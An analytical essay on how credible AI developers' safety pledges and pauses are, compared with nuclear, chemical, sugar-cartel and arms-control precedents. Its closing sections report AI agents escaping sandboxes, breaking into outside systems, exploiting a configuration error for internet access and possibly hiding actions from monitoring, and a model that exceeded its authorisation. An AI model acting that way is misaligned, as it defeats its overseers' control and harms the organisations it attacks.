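The lack of practice is harder to dismiss. Developers may get only one race to build the most powerful systems, so they may resemble people in their first game, whose choices depend only weakly on the prospect of future dealings. Advisers can explain the incentives, but a developer also has to believe that its rival has understood them. Making smaller agreements first would give both some experience. But reckless developers also keep small promises in Kydd's model, so a good record might make rivals more confident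 than they should be.

In other ways, the laboratory is easier than the real race. Participants in the race experiment had one rival and saw its every move, which is better verification than any developer can expect. They still acted unsafely more than half the time. If people do copy a rival's unsafe moves, letting developers see everything their rivals do could spread unsafe conduct as well as safe conduct. But the participants were anonymous and had made no promises, whereas developers' executives know one another, can negotiate for months and can put money at stake.

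In the simulations, players could also change the situation by bringing in a government or stealing a model. Real developers have that freedom too. A penalty that works in a laboratory experiment, where nobody can leave the game or argue with the organiser, may fail against a company that can move its training abroad or challenge the inspector's findings in court.

Fernández Domingos and Han propose adding commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns to their race. One useful version would let players post a deposit before the first round, and would vary the deposit's size and the chance of detecting a breach. Each participant should play several races, so that inexperience could not explain a weak response to the deposit.

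## The record of other industries and of arms control

Nuclear utilities, chemical companies, sugar refiners and hostile states have all had to decide whether to rely on their rivals' promises, with far more at stake than in an experiment. Their history shows how such promises held up over years. It is weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment, because nobody chose at random in which industries rivals would inspect each other.

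### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to police its own standards and submit to stricter regulation. Two months later the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that they fund and whose board is mostly their own chief executives. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), presents what followed as a surprising success for self-regulation. The operators were hostages of each other because an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

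The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 members, of whom a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third were staff of other utilities who joined for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the site's data and two weeks at the plant, where it also watched the operators handle simulated emergencies.

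INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president took the 26 utilities' chief executives into a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain the grade to the others on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all conference attendees, INPO named only the plants that had received a 1. Claims Journal (2010) quotes the chairman of American Electric Power, who said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units and knew less about two of its coal-fired ones.

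Poor grades brought a financial penalty as well as embarrassment. The operators jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and charges less for sites with good grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from another source, and the insurer's board would soon discuss cancelling its cover. According to the oil spill commission, no utility had ever left INPO.

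The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can also close a plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. INPO pressed the company for more than two years with further inspections, meetings and letters, but the problems continued. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down, and when the company submitted a plan for restarting it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan. Several top executives lost their jobs. The case established INPO's reputation, but INPO's own pressure had not succeeded before the NRC stepped in.

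INPO's powers are now more explicit. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which INPO helped to write, explains that INPO can take its complaints to a utility's board of directors and can suspend the utility's membership. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the utility has not reported it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out. In 2011 the insurer could read the grades at INPO's office but could not take copies. It now receives the evaluation reports. Members may not pass these reports to outsiders or use them for competitive advantage.

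### How much did shared liability matter?

Under the Price-Anderson Act, operators also share the cost of compensating the public. If an accident at one plant causes more damage than its own liability insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must pay what the NRC calls retrospective premiums. Devanney argues in a blog post that the Act created a "suicide pact", and that the utilities founded INPO when Three Mile Island made them realise they were insuring each other.

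This explanation probably gives too much weight to the Act. In 1979 an owner could have to pay at most $5 million per reactor after an accident. If INPO had cut the chance of a major accident elsewhere by one percentage point, the owner of one reactor would have saved $50,000 on average. Congress raised the maximum to $63 million in 1988, and it now exceeds $150 million, so the same reduction would now be worth more than $1.5 million. In 1979 the utilities had much more to fear from the government, which might close their reactors or refuse to license new ones.

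That shared danger did not come from a contract, so nobody had to negotiate its size or prove who was at fault. But it did little to restrain a utility that thought an accident unlikely. Utilities also faced penalties for carelessness before an accident happened, through lower INPO grades, higher premiums from their insurer and possible plant closure by the NRC.

### Did INPO make plants safer?

The oil spill commission credits INPO with part of a large improvement at nuclear plants. Over 30 years, emergency reactor shutdowns became much rarer, plants ran more efficiently, and the commission's measure of radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its level in the 1980s. But every operator belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC was also tightening its own rules in the same years.

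The improvement also partly paid for itself, because a plant that avoids breakdowns sells more electricity. INPO was therefore often asking utilities to do something that was in their own interest once they knew how. A company that promised to delay a profitable AI model would sacrifice profit by keeping its promise, and INPO's record provides little evidence on whether grades and peer pressure could make it do so.

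American utilities also had little reason to fear each other as competitors. When they founded INPO, most were monopolies in their own regions, so a utility in Ohio lost no customers by helping one in Pennsylvania. Some now compete, but according to the NRC's 2026 report, they still value sharing safety lessons. Even so, they share information about how to avoid accidents and keep data on the power market to themselves.

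### Responsible Care

The chemical industry had a similar reason to regulate itself. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required all members to take part.

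The programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much, and could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the results to the association. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

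King and Lenox used reports of toxic emissions that American factories have had to file with the government since 1987. Their data cover 3,606 chemical facilities and about 1,500 companies up to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is. A pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol, because the threshold for reporting an accidental release is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol.

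They then estimated how much a facility with a given number of employees would normally emit in each year and each branch of the industry. A facility's score was positive if it emitted more than this and negative if it emitted less. A company's score was the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by facility size. With these scores, they could compare a small paint factory with a large fertiliser plant and see whether a company was improving faster than others of its kind.

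Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme. Once in it, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The difference was small but statistically significant, at about 6% of a standard deviation a year. After 1990, total emissions fell about 11 percentage points a year faster than before among non-members, but only about 2 points faster among members.

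The evidence that the programme failed to help its members is stronger than the evidence that it made them worse. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, which removes permanent differences between companies, the slower improvement in members' scores was no longer statistically significant. That test has little power, however, because it relies only on the few companies that joined or left. Members might also have reported their emissions more fully, or might already have made the easiest cuts. Emissions are also only one of the things the programme covered, and it might have prevented accidents, which the data don't measure.

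Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses three ways self-regulation programmes go wrong. Bad performers may join to improve their image (adverse selection), members may make less effort after joining (moral hazard), and companies may leave others to restore the industry's reputation (free riding). In Responsible Care, a company with poor practices could display the same badge as a careful one, so the programme may even have made it harder for outsiders to tell them apart.

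The chemical industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half in these years. Someone who compared only the members' emissions before and after the programme began would have seen a large improvement and might have credited Responsible Care. The oil spill commission, citing other research, describes the programme as a success that worked through peer pressure. Executives of leading companies may well have pressed the laggards at meetings, but the emissions data show no sign that this worked. If AI developers adopt a common pledge and their models become safer, it will be hard to tell whether the pledge was responsible if every leading developer has signed, because there will be no comparable developer outside it.

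The industry later made the programme stricter. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the programme's defenders replied that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would verify a mandatory security programme. Basta, writing in the trade press, describes compliance and auditing as mandatory. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, in which King discusses his work, mentions a federal report that credited his study with Lenox with directly helping the programme live up to its promise. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so they cannot show whether certification reduced pollution. An auditor who certifies a management system checks whether a company has procedures and follows them, and a company can do both without reducing its emissions.

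King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need explicit penalties from "informed outsiders". Chief executives in both industries met and could shame each other. But the nuclear executives were discussing grades that someone else had given. They also knew INPO could take a bad case to the NRC, as it had done twice by the time King and Lenox wrote.

### How sugar refiners caught cheats

Cartels are useful evidence because their members promise restraint that each could profit by abandoning, and they usually have to enforce these promises without courts because the agreement is illegal. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed studies of many cartels and found that they lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and some survived for decades. Cheating destroyed some of them, but a bigger problem was that new competitors entered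 the market or members could not agree on how to adapt to changing conditions.

In December 1927, fourteen companies with nearly all of America's capacity for refining cane sugar formed a cartel called the Sugar Institute. Louis Placé, an executive at one of the companies, took more than 500 pages of unusually candid notes on its meetings between January 1929 and mid-1930. Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication and Collusion*, used the notes to work out how the refiners controlled each other.

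The Institute did not fix the price of sugar. A refiner that openly cut its price gained little anyway, because the others matched the cut within minutes and customers waited for them to do so. The danger was a secret discount, so the Institute made rules against anything that could hide one:

| How a refiner could hide a discount | What the Institute required |
|---|---|
| Sell good sugar as damaged sugar | Report the amount, place, reason and price of every sale of damaged sugar |
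| Give a favoured customer longer to pay | Allow every customer the same period |
| Let a broker charge less for storage | Don't store sugar with brokers' warehouses |
| Let a customer take delivery late, after the price had risen | Enforce delivery within 30 days |
| Ship by a private barge at a low rate | Register every such shipment |

The refiners gave up savings to make secret discounts harder. Some large buyers in Buffalo wanted delivery by barge and would have paid the higher railway rate for it, but the Institute refused because barges made discounts too easy to hide. The refiners also had to keep adding rules at their weekly meetings to close loopholes that some of them had found. AI developers might similarly have to give up some efficient ways of working, such as spreading a training run over many sites, if these made a limit impossible to check.

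When a refiner suspected another of cheating, it brought the accusation to a meeting. A member that retaliated without first making its case risked being accused itself. An investigator once produced an invoice that seemed to prove that the refiner Godchaux had sold sugar to a forbidden broker. Placé examined it and concluded that it only reflected how Godchaux kept its books, and the Institute told all the members about the mistake. In another case, two refiners disagreed about whether a standard shipping term required the seller to load a customer's barge for free.

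The refiners punished breaches mildly. They often did nothing about a single breach once the culprit had stopped, whereas in the theory of repeated dealings set out earlier, each side responds to a single breach by racing forever. If the breach continued, the other refiners did the same thing. When one refiner let customers take delivery late, for instance, others threatened to do so too, and the Institute began circulating weekly figures on undelivered sugar so that they could respond quickly. The South, where refiners broke many rules at once, was the only place where a member threatened to have the whole code suspended.

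Genesove and Mullin think one reason for this leniency was that the refiners sold through brokers who earned a commission on every sale. A broker gained more from a secret discount than the refiner did, so a breach did not prove that the refiner had meant to cheat. One refiner took contract enforcement away from its sales department for the same reason. An AI developer's managers could likewise intend to keep to a limit while a research team, under pressure for results, quietly exceeded it.

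The agreement worked fairly well for its members. The refiners' margin rose by 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds of sugar compared with the three years before, and as a share of the price, it reached about three-quarters of what Genesove and Mullin consider a realistic monopoly level. But the higher price attracted outsiders. Foreign refined sugar, mostly from Cuba, rose from less than 0.5% of American consumption to almost 15% in 1933, and Coca-Cola, the largest buyer, switched to it entirely. The Supreme Court outlawed most of the Institute's practices in 1936.

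The sugar refiners would not show each other their accounts, but they let the Sugar Institute's staff audit the accounts and combine the figures into industry totals. But Genesove and Mullin's *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* points out that a trade association cannot audit its members as thoroughly as a company's head office can audit its own divisions.

Matching a rival's discounts suited the sugar trade as a deterrent because a discount took a few customers for a few weeks, and a rival could copy it the next day. Matching would do less to deter an AI developer whose secret training run produced a lasting lead.

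### Inspecting missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union, though hostile, allowed each other far more access than the sugar refiners did. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, they agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them while the other side's inspectors watched. Until inspections stopped in 2001, each country could also visit the other's declared sites at short notice, at first 20 times a year and by the end 10.

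Each side also kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned. It still made the SS-25, which was legal but had a first stage that looked much the same from outside. The Americans installed an X-ray machine at the gate to tell the two missiles apart without dismantling them. A complete ban made the inspectors' work easier, because a single SS-20 would have proved a breach. If the treaty had allowed each side 100 such missiles, inspectors would have had to find and count them all.

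During negotiations over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States asked for the right to inspect any site at any time. In 1987 the Soviet Union, which had long resisted inspections, indicated that it would agree. The United States then backed away from the proposal because its intelligence agencies and weapons manufacturers did not want Soviet inspectors in their buildings. The final treaty allowed inspections only at declared sites.

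Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty covered only declared sites, so a country could build a banned missile elsewhere without inspectors seeing it. The American government later concluded that Russia had begun testing a banned cruise missile in the late 2000s, after the inspections had ended. It publicly accused Russia in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied any breach. If the American account is right, about five years passed between the first tests and the public accusation, and about ten between the first tests and the end of the treaty.

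### When inspection reveals too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) argues that the American retreat reflects a general problem. A state will sign an arms agreement only if it can monitor the other side closely enough to know that it is complying. But that monitoring may also reveal where the monitored state's forces are weak and how to attack them. If proving compliance requires more access than a state can safely allow, there is no agreement that both sides would accept, even if both would be better off without the arms race.

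Inspections that verify a state's compliance can also expose secrets that its rivals could use against it. "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" finds this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the rivalry of the great powers between the world wars and in the Cold War. Iraq had grounds for its fears, because American intelligence used the United Nations inspections of the 1990s to listen to the communications of Saddam Hussein's security services. Even a government that had given up its banned weapons would have had a reason to obstruct such inspectors.

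The prisoner's dilemma used earlier can show how narrow the room for agreement may be. Mutual restraint pays each developer 3, a race pays 1, and cheating on a developer that holds back brings an extra 2. Suppose that more intrusive inspections catch more breaches but also leak more secrets:

| Inspectors may | Chance of catching a breach | Cost of leaks to each developer | Payoff from restraint after leaks |
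|---|---|---|---|
| Visit declared sites | 20% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Stay at declared sites | 40% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Go anywhere at any time | 80% | 2.5 | 0.5 |

If each developer can post a bond of 5, inspectors have to catch at least 40% of breaches to deter cheating. They can do this without leaving declared sites, and restraint is still worth 1.5 to each developer, more than the 1 from a race. If each can post only 4, inspectors have to catch 50%, which would require access to any place at any time. Restraint would then be worth only 0.5 to each developer, so both would rather race. A larger bond can therefore substitute for some access, and so can a tool like the X-ray machine, which gives inspectors the information they need and reveals little else.

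Developers may find the trade-off between verification and secrecy easier than states do. A leaked method reduces a company's lead but does not expose the company to attack. If two evenly matched developers learn similar secrets from each other, their losses partly cancel out. A leader has more to lose than a follower, so it may refuse access that its rivals would welcome. Careless inspectors could also let outsiders steal a model, which would hurt everyone.

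INPO controls who sees its inspection results. When it shares a lesson from one plant with the rest of the industry, it removes the plant's name. But the inspectors include employees of other utilities, who see everything at the plant. Utilities that did not compete could accept this. An AI developer that let a rival's engineers watch its training methods for two weeks could lose more than it gained from the agreement. This is a problem for Musk's proposal that competitors examine each other's models.

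### What AI developers lack

The successful arrangements all relied on qualified outsiders to check the conduct of the company or country. Responsible Care at first had no such checks. The standards body that Hassabis has proposed could provide them for AI, provided that its staff were as capable as the developers' own. INPO gets capable staff by borrowing experts from its members and matching the industry's salaries. Both methods would be harder to use in AI, because developers pay their best researchers far more than utilities pay engineers, and a researcher on loan would return to one of the competitors.

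The nuclear operators could also rely on existing penalties, since the insurer could raise a premium and the NRC could close a plant. The leading AI developers have no mutual insurer, and no American agency licenses them as the NRC licenses reactors. The sugar refiners managed without either, but they could respond to a breach almost at once and lost little in the meantime.

Nuclear operators also don't have to worry about competition from unlicensed reactors. The sugar refiners had nearly all of their industry's capacity in 1927, but their promises to each other could not keep out Cuban sugar, and they lost customers within a year. A slowdown among American AI developers would similarly leave Chinese companies, and any new company the agreement did not cover, free to catch up.

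Finally, AI developers have not yet agreed on what they would count as going too fast, whereas the people who designed these earlier checks knew what they were looking for. A reactor's emergency shutdowns are easy to count, a late delivery leaves a record, and an SS-20 missile was more than 16 metres long.

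## The record of AI companies' pledges and pauses

AI developers have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's INPO, but they have made public safety promises for years. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to look for dangers in their own models by attacking them (red-teaming), protect model weights from theft, label AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models can and can't do. None of the commitments required a company to slow down. The White House attached no penalties and set up no way to check whether companies kept their promises.

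### Grading the promises made to governments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded all 16 companies. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

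The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. The abstract gives the average for that commitment as 17% and the results section gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the scores reported for individual companies. Companies did next worst on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. They did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, but half of them made no such models and passed automatically.

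Every company published what its models could do, which is also good advertising. Protecting weights is expensive and wins few customers, so the pattern is roughly what one would expect if companies kept only the promises that suited them. But security is also the subject a careful company has most reason to keep quiet about, and Wang and colleagues gave no credit for anything kept private. A score of zero therefore means they found no adequate public evidence, and the company may still have kept its word. The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed anything, since a company might have taken the same steps without them.

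According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), twenty companies promised in connection with the Seoul AI summit of May 2024 to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. But each company could choose its own levels, and eight of the twenty had not published the safety framework that was supposed to include them.

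Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

These low marks partly reflect a demanding standard, which the researchers adapted from a proposal one of them had helped write. They graded documents, not conduct, so a company could behave better or worse than its framework suggests. More important for a rival, they found that most companies say they "may consider" steps such as pausing, or will take them "as appropriate", and don't make clear who has the final say. Several measure their own risk against their competitors', so if one company becomes less careful,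 the others may follow without breaking their word.

### Claude's delay in 2022

Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 but held it back until after OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. CSET chose the delay as one of its two main examples of companies showing responsibility through actions, not just words. It argued that giving up revenue made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible and helped establish a norm against rushing. CSET's other example was the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4, a report on the model's risks and safeguards.

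CSET called Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude an instalment cost. The delay did grow month by month, but Anthropic had not committed to continuing it and could have released Claude at any time. Sunk cost is a better description, because Anthropic could not recover the lost months whatever it did later.

A costly signal also has to reach the people it is meant to reassure, and the general public learned of the delay only after it ended. Some commenters suspect that OpenAI heard about Claude and hurried to release ChatGPT as a result, though nobody has shown this. If they are right, the delay had the opposite of its intended effect, because a rival that hears of a finished but unreleased model may take it as a threat rather than a sign of restraint.

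It is also hard to say how much Anthropic gave up. It was a small research company without an established product, and nobody knew how popular chatbots would become. A reckless company in the same position might have waited too, for lack of staff or computing power. Amodei later likened the decision to a prisoner's dilemma. In *Prisoner's dilemma* (2024), he complains that the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes those that behave responsibly.

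The delay was a poor guide to Anthropic's conduct in 2024, although a rival could reasonably have concluded in 2022 that the company was cautious. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on a forum for effective altruists, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models and would not push the frontier forward. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as at the frontier. The company never published such a promise, so a breach is difficult to prove.

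### OpenAI's offer to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

If rivals believed this promise, it could slow a race, because a developer that expected OpenAI to join it near the end would have less reason to cut corners to stay ahead. But OpenAI would have to keep the promise when it had the most to lose, after spending years and many billions of dollars trying to win. OpenAI also decides whether the other project shares its values, whether it is safe enough and how close it is to success. OpenAI has put down no deposit, and the charter gives a competitor no clear way to enforce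 the promise.

Competitors' forecasts have since come near OpenAI's suggested trigger. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of models arriving within two years that would cross the company's higher danger thresholds, including one for dramatically faster AI research. That isn't quite a better-than-even chance of AGI, and OpenAI could say in good faith that the condition had not been met. No public record shows OpenAI invoking the clause or agreeing with anyone how to judge when it applies, so it amounts to cheap talk.

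### A fifth of the computers

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, over four years. A developer short of computing power would give up a good deal by keeping this promise, because chips being used for safety research can't be used to build or sell models.

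OpenAI's promise was hard to check because the company did not publish how much computing power it had. The wording also let the team's share shrink as the company grew. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of capacity in July 2023 and 1,000 two years later. The team's 20 units would have fallen from 20% of the total to 2%. If the 20 units were a total to be spread over four years, the team would have received only five a year.

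In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. These accounts come from insiders, some of them anonymous, and no outsider has audited the figures. Delivering the chips would have been a sunk cost for OpenAI, but the announcement on its own was cheap talk. The employees who had been promised the chips were the people best placed to expose a breach.

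### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more detailed promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. One level concerned models that could help people make biological weapons. Anthropic promised to pause training and release if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

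The policy seems to have changed Anthropic's behavior. Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, says that the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something like it. Building the filters took work from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal made it harder for them to refuse. Anthropic switched these protections on in May 2025. Karnofsky is not a neutral witness, though he admits he is unsure the filters were worth the effort.

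Anthropic also changed its requirements as they fell due. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists among its revisions that in March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May 2025, it decided that its security need not withstand sophisticated insiders. It explained that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers in question did not depend mainly on theft. That may be right, but a rival would have noticed that Anthropic made this change in the same month that it activated the new protections.

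On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy removed the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that one company might be unable to achieve the most demanding safeguards alone. It quoted a report by the research institute RAND, which judged that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible". In the policy, Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research.

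Anthropic had also found that its thresholds were hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But even a laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but such ambiguous evidence was unlikely to persuade them.

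Karnofsky adds that the promise was distorting Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop work, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. When a developer assesses its own models, a larger bond gives it more reason to underestimate their capabilities, so bonds would work better if someone else ran the tests.

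He also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat another's pause as an opportunity. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same. His objection is stronger if these companies would rather race than have everyone hold back, perhaps because they expect to win. In that case a conditional promise would not tempt them, and only an outside penalty or a change in how they saw the danger could make them slow down.

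### What the critics answered

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, accept that the collective problem is real but think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, doing so would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports, in which it can say that the danger is too high and proceed anyway, and such a report would cause less alarm than a pause. They also worry that companies that copied the original policy will copy the retreat but not the new reports.

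Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than many people thought. A footnote in the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could also rewrite the policy at any time. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they conclude that it is better for the company to admit it wouldn't than to leave in place a promise it would not honour.

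Their conclusion is reasonable on the question of honesty, but it doesn't restore the value of Anthropic's word. People who had relied on the promise complained that the company had let them think it was more binding than it was, and Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz argues that the bar for changing safety rules needs to be much higher, especially when a pending event makes a rule inconvenient, and that companies should sometimes accept real disadvantages from a rule even after they have come to think it foolish. This is the central point for a rival, because a promise that a company will keep only while it seems wise gives little protection if the company changes its mind.

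Anthropic replaced the promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. It promises to delay only models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams in sensitive fields. Its promise to match a competitor's better safeguards is not limited to those models.

| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Yes, until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses the lead |
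| All competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk | Yes, until its own precautions are as good as theirs |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Not necessarily, but it will make a significant effort to match it |
| Competitors are level or close behind, and at least one is careless | No |

The last row is not in the policy, but it follows from the others and describes the race most people fear. In the first row, Anthropic gives up only time that its lead allows it to spare. The second row is a true conditional commitment, but a single careless competitor cancels it. Anthropic also says it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Competitors would have to let someone verify their precautions before the promise could take effect, and if they all adopted the same rule, each might wait for the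 others to go first.

Anthropic can also change the policy without advance notice, because it promises only to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July, though some may be only small corrections. A rival that held back because of the policy might learn of a change only when Anthropic was already free to act on it. Six months' notice of any weakening would be a small burden on an honest developer and would give its rivals time to respond.

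Investors do not seem to have minded that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The company later raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Its fast-growing sales probably explain most of that, so the valuation is weak evidence of what investors thought about the policy. Still, it fits the earlier suspicion that shareholders are unlikely to punish a company for dropping a restraint on itself.

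### Pauses after accidents

When Anthropic gave up its promise, an executive defended the decision by asking whether it made sense to keep unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' help. Karnofsky did not believe that any leading developer would pause significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's. Within six months, both OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped some of their training.

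OpenAI paused some training after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which it was supposed to work. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, describes a two-week pause in training aimed at releasing its latest models, and a hold until 28 August on its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

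Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly. In a post at the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped training again on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their sandboxes. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its monitoring and resumed training on 1 October.

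These pauses cost the companies something, but a rival should learn little from them about how cautious the companies are. A reckless developer would also want to stop its agents from breaking into other people's computers, since it could face lawsuits, investigations and damage to its own systems. Suppose a rival thinks OpenAI is equally likely to be cautious or reckless, and expects a cautious developer to pause after such an escape 95% of the time and a reckless one 80% of the time. Seeing the pause should raise its estimate of the chance that OpenAI is cautious from 50% to only about 54%.

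A rival could learn more from the length of a pause. A developer that stays idle after fixing the fault is giving up time for some reason other than the repair. OpenAI resumed after 11 days, once it had made its fixes. In the earlier example of a delayed model, a reckless developer would have waited up to two months to win its rivals' trust.

Rivals also could not easily follow OpenAI's pause. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had restarted training on 1 October. A competitor that had also paused and was relying on public statements to decide when to resume would have lost three weeks. The Straits Times also reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year, including one that could have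 let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to admit evaluators, who might in future be able to confirm both the repairs and the dates.

The pauses showed that a leading developer can stop some of its most important work for two weeks and survive. That weakens the claim that no developer can slow down alone, though only for short pauses. Neither company is known to have made its pause conditional on the other's conduct, so the pauses provide little evidence about whether rivals would reciprocate restraint.

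### Models held back

A cancelled release is easier for competitors to see than a halted training run. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

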